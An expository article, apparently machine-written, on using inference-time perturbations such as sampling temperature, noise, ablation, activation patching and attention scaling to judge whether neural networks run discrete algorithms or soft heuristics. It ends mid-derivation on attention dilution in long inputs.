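# Inference-time perturbations as evidence about what kind of computation a neural network performs

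## What do "discrete algorithm" and "soft heuristic" mean for a neural network?

An inference-time perturbation is a change to a trained neural network while it runs, without further training. Researchers can change the network's internal values, its weights, or the rule that picks an output from its scores. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, researchers add noise to a layer or delete a component, observe how the answers change, and often infer from this what kind of computation the network performs. A network might seem to follow exact steps, as a computer program does, if it keeps answering correctly under noise, or to blend many rough rules of thumb if its answers slowly get worse.

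The question arises because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but don't write its computation by hand. Training sets the weights, which can number in the billions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour can run radically different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. The difference may not show until the inputs change.

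### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The network then applies a stack of layers, each made of an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After layer L it is simply a sum:

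stream after layer L = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

This makes deleting a component a natural experiment to run, because it removes one term from a sum. But later terms depend on earlier ones, so the deletion also changes the input to everything downstream.

Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length in dimensions. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of the values, after a linear map, to the stream. With a temperature T, softmax gives the item with score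 sᵢ the weight

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The weights sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5 and flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2, but their order never changes. The ratio between the top two weights is exp(margin / T), where the margin is the gap between the top two scores, so a large margin keeps the top weight well above the second even when T rises considerably. As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, which is hard attention.

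The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons. In the original transformer the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron's value scales one fixed output vector, so the MLP's output is again a sum, with one scaled vector per neuron.

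*VISIT* (2023) describes three steps that follow the last layer in models such as GPT-2. The network normalises the final stream vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Sampling temperature divides the logits before softmax.

### Normalisation discards overall scale

Current transformers also normalise the stream at many points along the way, typically before each attention part and each MLP. A common version is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain g:

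RMSNorm(x) = g · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Multiplying x by any positive number c multiplies its root mean square by the same factor, since RMS(cx) = c · RMS(x). The two factors cancel, so RMSNorm(cx) = RMSNorm(x). With the gain set to 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). In practice, code adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is approximate. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. *Layer Normalization* (2016) showed that this also discards scale. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also discards any constant added to every entry.

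Normalisation affects how several perturbation results should be interpreted. Multiplying the whole residual stream by ten just before the final normalisation leaves the logits unchanged in every transformer of this design, so the result is not evidence about a particular network's mechanism. The same scaling does have an effect earlier in the network. The next component receives its usual normalised input and computes its usual output, but adds it to a stream ten times larger, so the output is a tenth of its usual size relative to the stream. The effect of noise also depends on its length relative to the stream.

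Deleting one component's contribution can also change the size of the others after normalisation. Suppose one component contributes (3, 0) to the stream and another contributes (0, 4), for a sum of (3, 4). RMSNorm scales the first contribution to (0.85, 0). If the second is deleted, RMSNorm scales the first to (1.41, 0) instead, even though the first component's output hasn't changed. Analysts usually leave normalisation out of their equations and fold it into the neighbouring weights, which Elhage and colleagues note is possible only "up to a variable scaling". That is a fair simplification for describing a single undisturbed run, but a perturbation can change the scaling.

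### Discrete or graded, general or piecemeal

The phrase "discrete algorithm or soft heuristic" combines two questions, and people who run perturbation experiments often answer one with evidence about the other.

One question is whether the states a network passes through are discrete or graded. A discrete state is an internal value that takes one of a few separated settings and returns to its setting after a small disturbance. For example, a network might update a value x at every step by the rule x → tanh(3x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. The value settles near +0.995 or −0.995. If a disturbance moves it from 0.995 to 0.7, the next two steps bring it to 0.970 and then 0.994. In graded computation, small changes in internal values carry meaning and pass through to the output. For example, if a network keeps a running total by the rule x → x + input, a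 disturbance of 0.3 still shifts the total by 0.3 a thousand steps later.

Some cases fall between the two. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a "behaviorally binary" subspace as a set of directions whose values affect later layers only through their signs. These values can vary smoothly, and nothing returns them to fixed levels, but the rest of the network responds to each one as it would to a switch.

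The other question is how much of the domain the method covers. A general procedure is one method that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. A bag of heuristics is a collection of partial rules, each valid for some inputs, whose contributions add up to an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use the phrase for something between a robust algorithm and a store of memorised question–answer pairs. They identify heuristics by the input patterns that make individual neurons fire. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) borrows the phrase but defines heuristics from the structure of the task, independently of any model's internals. A network can fit one definition without fitting the other. Enough of the right neurons, each responding to a partial pattern, could together compute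 a function that is correct for every input, and it would then be odd not to call the whole a general procedure.

All four combinations are possible. A finite-state machine, for example, is discrete and general. To decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, it needs two states, "even" and "odd", and a rule to switch states on a 1 and stay in the same state on a 0. This rule works for strings of any length. Barez and colleagues note that researchers were extracting such machines from recurrent networks in the early 1990s.

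Addition by rotating angles is just as general, but its states are graded. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270°, and adding 5 turns it by another 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. An error of 10° in the first angle is still 10° in the total, but the answer is correct because the hours are 30° apart and the total is rounded to the nearest one. Some small networks trained on modular addition use rotations of this sort. A network's output token is always one item from a list, so a discrete output isn't evidence that the network's internal states are discrete.

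A lookup table has discrete entries but does not generalise, because it has no output for an input without an entry. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as memorisation, and whether it counts as a heuristic is debatable. It belongs on the piecemeal side because each entry is a rule that applies to only one input.

The remaining combination is a computation that is both graded and piecemeal, in which many small contributions together produce the output. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models this way. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron might slightly raise the logits of all answers between 150 and 180, while other neurons do the same for different sets that also contain 158. The small increases to the logit of 158 add up.

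A noise experiment gives evidence about the network's states, and a test on unfamiliar inputs gives evidence about its coverage. If small disturbances pass through to the output, the network could still be using an algorithm with continuous states, such as the clock, so this result alone doesn't show that it uses heuristics.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long known that, with enough freedom in labelling a system's states, almost any system can be said to run almost any algorithm. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt in interpretability to set a stricter standard. Under this standard, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on both have matching effects.

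Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through a small case in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The input is two pairs of bits, and the correct output is 1 if both pairs contain equal bits or both contain unequal bits. The candidate algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

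Their network for the task has four neurons in its first layer. Two compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the first two bits are equal, and one is positive otherwise, so together they represent B₁. The other two represent B₂ in the same way, using the second pair of bits. Later neurons combine the four values into a number that is positive when exactly one pair is equal and zero otherwise, where zero represents the answer 1.

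On a base input, 1 1 0 0, both pairs are equal, so the algorithm computes B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1 and outputs 1. On a source input, 0 1 1 0, both pairs are unequal, so B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and the output is again 1. An interchange intervention reruns the algorithm on the base input but forces B₁ to its value from the source run. B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1, so the output is 0, which neither input produces without the intervention. The same operation on a network is called activation patching. Copying the activations of the two neurons for B₁ from the source run into the base run also changes the network's output to 0. The network implements the algorithm only if its outputs match the algorithm's under these interventions for every pair of base and source inputs and for both variables.

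The same paper describes another circuit that gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the first two bits are equal, as B₁ does. The other, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies D₂. Forcing D₁ to its source value leaves the answer at 1, where the first algorithm requires 0. This is because the output does not depend on D₁, even though D₁ carries the right information.

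Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the match as a percentage. Interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes as a graded measure of abstraction, is the percentage of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Trained networks also do not keep each variable in its own group of neurons. For a network trained on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of individual neurons lined up with the algorithm, but that rotating the coordinates of a layer exposed the variables.

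This approach depends heavily on which changes of coordinates are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task using language models with random weights. Allowing only linear maps blocks that result, but false matches are still possible. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear maps that pass the test by joining two directions that the model does not connect. A match under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements an algorithm. A mismatch refutes only the particular pairing of variables and internal values under test.

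### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

The equality task has only sixteen inputs, so a researcher can test both circuits on all of them, and both pass. For larger tasks, a test covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. For example, there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a table storing the answers to 10,000 of them would score 100% on a test made of those same 10,000.

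If the tester keeps the test questions out of the training data, success on them makes a pure lookup table very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics whose rules happen to cover the range from which the tester drew the questions, and it is no evidence about whether the network's states are graded or discrete.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) quantifies the limit by comparing a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feed-forward chain that has the same input–output law at the delay where the experimenter reads the answer. Behaviour at that delay gives no evidence about which of the two is running, however many trials the experimenter collects. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

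### How far a result should move an opinion

Those odds come from a rule that applies to any perturbation. A result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is likelier under the first. In symbols, for an algorithm hypothesis A and a heuristics hypothesis H:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a network keeps its accuracy under some perturbation, and that this would happen with probability 0.9 if the network ran an algorithm and 0.6 if it used heuristics. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began at even odds should now hold odds of 1.5 to 1 that the network runs an algorithm, a probability of 60%. That is a rise of only ten percentage points, even though the result was very likely if the network ran an algorithm.

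A loss of accuracy would have been stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.1 if the network runs the algorithm and 0.4 if it relies on heuristics, so it would have lowered the probability of the algorithm hypothesis from 50% to 20%. An experiment like this can provide stronger evidence against the algorithm hypothesis than for it.

Weak results can accumulate if they are independent. Eight such results with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio above 20 to 1, and the single-unit recordings above gave a ratio of only about 1.2 per trial. Repeating one perturbation on a thousand prompts measures the size of its effect precisely, but the ratio stays at 1 if both hypotheses predict an effect of that size.

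The claim that a network uses heuristics doesn't assign a probability to any result until someone specifies which heuristics and how they combine. In a likelihood ratio comparing an algorithm with heuristics, this probability is usually the harder one to supply. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* usefully writes out the correct rule and several heuristic rules as rival models, then scores each against what the language model does, both normally and under intervention.

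The point at which a perturbation enters the computation also limits which mechanisms it can distinguish. For example, two mechanisms that produce the same logits for the final softmax will respond identically to any change in sampling temperature.

| Perturbation | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Divides all logits by one number | After the last layer, before the softmax over tokens |
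| Attention scaling | Multiplies or divides a head's attention scores | Inside the head, before its softmax |
| Noise | Adds random numbers | Residual stream, neuron values or weights |
| Ablation | Replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value | Output of a head, an MLP or a neuron |
| Activation patching | Swaps in the value from a run on another input | Any internal value, such as the stream at one layer and position |
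| Rescaling the stream | Multiplies the whole vector by one number | Residual stream; the next normalisation cancels it for the component that follows |

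## What can changing the sampling temperature show?

Sampling temperature is the easiest perturbation to apply, because most software for running language models offers it as a setting. It is also the shallowest, since it acts only on the network's final logits.

### A single token

Suppose a network gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.87. A temperature of 0.5 turns the logits into 8, 4 and 0 and raises that probability to 0.98, while a temperature of 2 turns them into 2, 1 and 0 and lowers it to 0.67. Anyone who has the logits can work out these figures without running the network again. The probabilities at T = 1 are also enough:

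p_T(i) = p₁(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p₁(j)^(1/T)

A temperature sweep on one token therefore adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1) for anyone who already has the logits from a single forward pass. The logits may still be informative. For instance, the highest-scoring wrong answers can be a clue to how the network reached the right one.

How well a network's answers hold up at high temperature depends on the gaps between its logits, not on whether it computes the answers exactly. Suppose a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock by the clock method, and its logit for each hour is ten times the cosine of the angle between that hour and the total. The right hour always gets the highest logit, so the method is correct on every input, but the logits of the hours on either side are only 1.34 lower. Sampling at T = 1 therefore gives the right hour about 65% of the time. A lookup table that puts the stored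 answer's logit 10 above every other hour's gives the right hour 99.95% of the time on the sums it contains, but it can't answer any others.

The overall size of the logits matters just as much. Doubling every weight in the matrix that produces the logits leaves the top token the same on every input, but the new network at T = 2 behaves exactly as the old one did at T = 1. It looks twice as robust to temperature, although nothing before the last matrix has changed.

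### Errors compound in long generations

A language model usually writes many tokens, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. Temperature then does affect what the network computes, because a different token early on changes the input to later forward passes.

Small differences in per-token probability become large differences in accuracy over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, each with the logits 4, 2 and 0, and the top token must be sampled every time. At T = 0.5, the top token has a probability of about 0.98 at each step, so the chance of success is about 69%. That chance falls to about 6% at T = 1 and 0.03% at T = 2, even though every forward pass ranks the right token first. Compounding alone can produce a fall this steep, so the fall isn't evidence of a fragile mechanism.

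The calculation assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer, which is often too pessimistic, because a model may word the same step differently or correct a mistake later. If the model answers a question correctly at temperature zero, multiplying the token probabilities along that answer gives the chance of producing the same text again, which is a lower bound on accuracy. The gap between the measured accuracy and this bound is more informative than the fall in accuracy, since it reflects alternative routes to the answer and recovery from errors. To separate the two, a researcher can force a single wrong token into the text, let the model continue at temperature zero, and count how often it still reaches the right answer.

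Unlikely tokens add to the problem because there are so many of them. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right one scores 20 above each of the others, the chance of drawing a wrong token is 0.02% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 1.3. Over 400 tokens, the chance of drawing no wrong tokens drops from 92% to 0.03%.

Real models can lose much of their accuracy over the same range. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

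In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the number of wrong answers didn't rise. The responses that did finish at a temperature of 1.3 were about as accurate as temperature-zero answers to the same questions in three of these models, and less accurate in the other three. In the three models that La Rosa tested up to a temperature of 2, accuracy also collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro, where a typical answer is about twice as long.

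La Rosa then applied samplers that discard the least likely tokens before each draw. On the fragile models with a full set of sampler tests, the best sampler for each task brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa picked the best sampler after seeing the results, so one chosen in advance would do somewhat worse. Most of the loss apparently came from unlikely tokens and the text that followed them, since it would be surprising for a filter on the output to repair nearly all of the loss if the higher temperature had exposed a weakness in how these models reason.

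Other recent measurements don't show one standard curve either. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), changing the temperature between 0 and 1 barely affected two Gemma 4 models on mechanics tasks. The other models got worse as the temperature rose when they answered without extended reasoning, while gpt-oss:20b improved with it.

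Low temperature can itself cause errors, because a model that always takes the top token may repeat itself indefinitely. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this for a version of Qwen3-32B with weights compressed to two bits. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%.

Some reported effects are too small to interpret. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found accuracies of 31.4%, 32.1%, 32.1% and 29.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and suggested that some randomness helps mathematical problem-solving. With 156 trials per setting, the increase from 31.4% to 32.1% is one more correct answer.

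### Temperature zero still varies

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman, sampled from a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero, included 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

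The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with its load. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference in the logits can change which one ranks first, and the texts diverge from there. After Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

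*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. So if a researcher deletes a component and the text changes at temperature zero, the deletion may not be the cause. Running the intact network several times under the same range of server loads shows how much the text would have changed anyway.

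### Confidence can change without the method

Comparing the temperature curves of two models is risky because training changes how confident they are. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text-predicting base model to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%. The model's entropy over the answer options, on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread), fell from 0.430 to 0.131. Sampled answers from the instruction-tuned model would therefore vary much less, although it is no better at picking the right option.

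Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has a similar effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during this training. Two of the models La Rosa tested share the Llama-3.1-8B base and differ only in their later training. One lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, and the other lost 19. The later training may have changed how the models solve problems as well as how confident they are, and the temperature curve can't separate the two effects.

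A network can also adjust its own temperature internally. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer of models including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons have large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix maps nearly to zero. They affect the output through the normalisation just before that matrix.

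A stream of three numbers is enough to show how this works. Suppose the final matrix reads only the first two, and the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5. An entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number, giving (3, 4, 12), which has a length of 13. RMSNorm rescales both vectors to the same length, so the first two numbers come out at 5/13 of their former size, and so do the logits. This has the same effect as a sampling temperature of 2.6. (GPT-2 uses LayerNorm instead, but the rescaling works in the same way.)

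To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. An ablation can therefore noticeably change a model's probabilities while almost never changing its top token. A researcher who records only the loss could mistake a change in confidence for damage to the method.

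Entropy neurons don't seem to be why post-training makes models more confident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, in base models and their post-trained versions.

### Averaging out errors in chess

Lowering the temperature can reveal something about the errors in a model's distribution. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained a separate model for each of three caps on the players' ratings, set at 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result. Each model was then rated on 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

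At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose five players each find the best move 60% of the time, and in every position three of them find it while the other two make different blunders. A model that imitates the group perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each blunder 0.2. Sampling at T = 1 is also right 60% of the time, but always choosing the most probable move is right every time. The paper proves more generally that if every player is equally likely to supply the training example for any position, a model that imitates them perfectly can't beat the best player at T = 1, but can at a low temperature if the most popular move is good enough.

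The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. If three of the five make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed to outperform the players in its data, since moves varied less in the games with the higher cap. But they could measure this variety only in positions that occur often, and raising the cap also changes the players' strength. The same pattern would appear if the model were too small to play above about 1500 on any data, so the experiment supports the diversity condition less strongly than the proof does.

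Compared with T = 1, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that low temperature removes occasional blunders.

The ratings are good evidence that the models' distributions contained better play than random draws from them showed. They aren't evidence about the method the models used to rank moves, because either a search through possible continuations or a large collection of pattern rules could put the best move first and still give some probability to blunders. According to the paper, low temperature removes errors and gives no sign of new abstract reasoning.

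### Sampling the output and disturbing the state

Sampling can also produce right answers that a model misses at temperature zero. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a model given many attempts per question solved different hard problems at different temperatures, but could solve the easy ones at all of them. Temperature can have this effect in language models because each sampled token changes the computation that follows.

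A network that outputs its whole answer at once has no such feedback. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 5 to 7 million parameters, solves puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly updating an internal state and then filling in every cell at once. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) compares two ways of getting varied answers from it without retraining. One method samples each cell from the final output distribution. The other adds random noise to the internal state at each of the main steps and takes the top token for every cell at the end. The paper counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, and reports results for output sampling at its best temperature.

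| Puzzles | No randomness | Output sampling | Noise in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil puzzles, 100 attempts | 81.2% | 81.5% | 96.0% |
| Hard Sudoku, 25 attempts | 88.9% | 89.0% | 98.4% |

Output sampling fails because it draws the cells independently after the computation has ended. If ten cells are wrong and each has a 10% chance of changing to the right digit, all ten change together once in ten billion attempts, even if every other cell stays correct. Noise in the state enters during the computation, so later steps can respond to it and settle on another complete, consistent grid. On one puzzle that the network normally failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the correct solution and the other 92 stayed stuck.

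Sampling the output shows which other answers have appreciable probability once the network has finished, while adding noise to the state shows where else the computation could have ended up. Someone who only sampled outputs might conclude that the network had no means of solving the remaining puzzles, when it did have the means to solve most of them. Only the noise experiment can help show whether the internal states are discrete, and that requires testing noise of different sizes.

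### Fresh and persistent noise

Temperature sampling is a form of noise on the logits. It picks each token exactly as often as a program that adds a random number to every logit and takes the highest total. The program draws a fresh number for each logit at every step from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, with its scale equal to the temperature.

The result changes if the program draws the random numbers once and reuses them at every step. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, A and B. A's logit is 0.4 higher at the first step, B's is 0.4 higher at the second, and the correct answer is AB. With fresh noise of scale 1, the correct token is sampled at each step with probability 0.60, so AB appears with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 and is the most common answer.

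Under persistent noise, the same random preference for A or B applies at both steps. AB appears only if that preference is smaller than 0.4 in either direction, which happens with probability 0.20. A stronger preference for A gives AA and a stronger one for B gives BB, each with probability 0.40. A majority vote over many runs is now wrong, although the logits and the scale of the noise are the same. If A had been the right choice at both steps, persistence would have raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.36 to 0.60.

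This difference matters for a claim about the weights of language models. Earlier in 2026, Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of language models, kept the altered versions that did best on 200 practice examples, and combined those versions' answers to new questions by vote. Accuracy often rose sharply, and they concluded that weights specialized for particular tasks lie close to a model's trained weights. Dufour and colleagues repeated the procedure but left the network unchanged and instead added persistent noise to the logits, different for each version.

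On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% without noise. When the best 50 of 1,000 random versions voted, noise in the weights raised the score to 74.7%, and noise on the logits alone raised it to 81.3%. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7, with a majority vote but no selection, reached 77.7%. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose random samples were too unreliable to vote on.

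Given these results, the gains are no longer good evidence for specialists near the trained weights, since a method that leaves the weights unchanged does as well. Such specialists could still exist. The same comparison would be a useful control for other experiments that add noise inside a network. A researcher can add noise to the logits alone, adjust it until it changes about as many tokens as the internal noise does, and check whether the internal noise has any effect that the logit noise doesn't.

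## What does sharpening or flattening attention show?

Attention has a temperature separate from the one used for sampling. Researchers change it by multiplying a head's attention scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant above 1 sharpens the weights and one below 1 flattens them. Either change alters what the head adds to the residual stream, which can affect every later layer within the same forward pass.

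Sharpening attention should have little effect on a head that selects one item, because nearly all its weight is already on that item. It should disrupt a head that averages over many items, because it replaces the average with a single item. If a network still works with fully sharpened attention, it might be retrieving items exactly, as a program does when it reads from memory.

### How much weight the best position gets

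Suppose a head attends over n positions, and one of them leads all the others by a margin D. Give the leader a score of D and the rest a score of 0. At temperature t, the leader contributes exp(D/t) to the softmax sum and each of the n − 1 others contributes 1, so the leader's weight is

w = exp(D/t) / (exp(D/t) + n − 1) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−D/t))

With D = 5 and t = 1, the leader gets a weight of 0.91 among 16 positions but only 0.13 among 1,024. A head can therefore be nearly hard on a short input and diffuse on a long one with the same margin. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the weight among 1,024 positions to 0.96. At t = 1, the margin would have to grow from 4.9 to 9.1 to keep the weight at 0.9 as the input grows from 16 to 1,024 positions.

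Sharpening changes some averaging heads but not others. Four positions with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. Multiplying the scores by 100 puts almost all the weight on the first position, as expected. But if all four scores are equal, each position keeps a weight of 0.25 at any temperature. An equal average therefore passes the sharpening test even though it depends on every position.

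Flattening mainly tests the margin. At t = 2, with 16 positions, the leading position's weight drops from 0.91 to 0.45 if its margin is 5, but stays above 0.99 if its margin is 20. An equal average doesn't change under flattening either. Neither sharpening nor flattening therefore distinguishes an equal average from a selection with a wide margin, but the attention weights themselves do.

### Scaling every weight by a thousand

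Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic version of the test in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. They studied what they call the saturated network, the limit a network approaches as all its weights are multiplied by an ever larger number. In this limit, attention becomes hard, and positions tied for the highest score share it equally.

Merrill and colleagues studied this limit because training makes weights larger. Across 104 saved checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, the overall size of the weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps. They proved that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights keep growing at the same rate.

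Real training stops long before that, so they measured how close trained models had come. They multiplied all of a model's weights by 1,000, ran the original and scaled versions on 100 English sentences, and compared the internal vectors at each layer by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

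| Model | Similarity between original and scaled versions |
|---|---|
| T5 and XLNet | At least 0.9 in the final layer |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 in the second-to-last layer, 0.65 in the final one |
| BERT | Lower than the other three pretrained models |
| Small language models (38 million parameters) | 1.00 |
| Models with random weights | About 0, except for T5, where it was higher but still below the trained model |

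RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that this is why it is closer to saturation. Consistent with this, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that the scores of some attention heads in the language model Pythia-12B kept growing roughly with the cube root of training time. At that rate, eight times as much training doubles the scores. Two networks that use the same method could therefore differ in how well they withstand sharpening only because one trained for longer.

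For the small models, the team also counted how many positions each head attended to after scaling. Most heads fell into two groups, one attending to about 1 position and the other to about 41. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so 41 is about the average number of available positions in the 83-token inputs. Heads in the second group were therefore averaging over every available position. These heads count as saturated because all their positions tie for the top score. Averaging with equal weights is also useful for exact computation. If a head averages a value that is 1 at every letter "a" and 0 elsewhere, it gets the proportion of a's, which later layers can use for counting.

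High cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the scaled network still works the same way. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but if the next layer uses only the sign of the second number, they lead to opposite answers. High similarity is weak evidence that the network works the same way when a layer's vectors share a large component that carries no information about the input.

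Low similarity is hard to interpret too, because multiplying all the weights does more than sharpen attention. A head's output passes through two scaled matrices, one for values and one for the projection back to the residual stream, so it grows by a factor of at least a million, while the token embeddings grow by only a thousand. The head's output then dominates the embedding it is added to, which alone could change what later layers compute, even in a model whose heads all select cleanly. Scaling only the attention scores and counting how often the predicted token changes would avoid both problems.

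### Dilution in long inputs

Even a head that selects cleanly on short inputs must eventually lose its focus on longer ones. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for any head that attends over the whole input at a fixed temperature above zero. Their proof starts from the spread δ, the difference between the highest and lowest scores a head can produce. No position contributes more than exp(highest/t) to the softmax sum, and the sum is at least n · exp(lowest/t), so

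weight of any position ≤ exp(δ/t) / n

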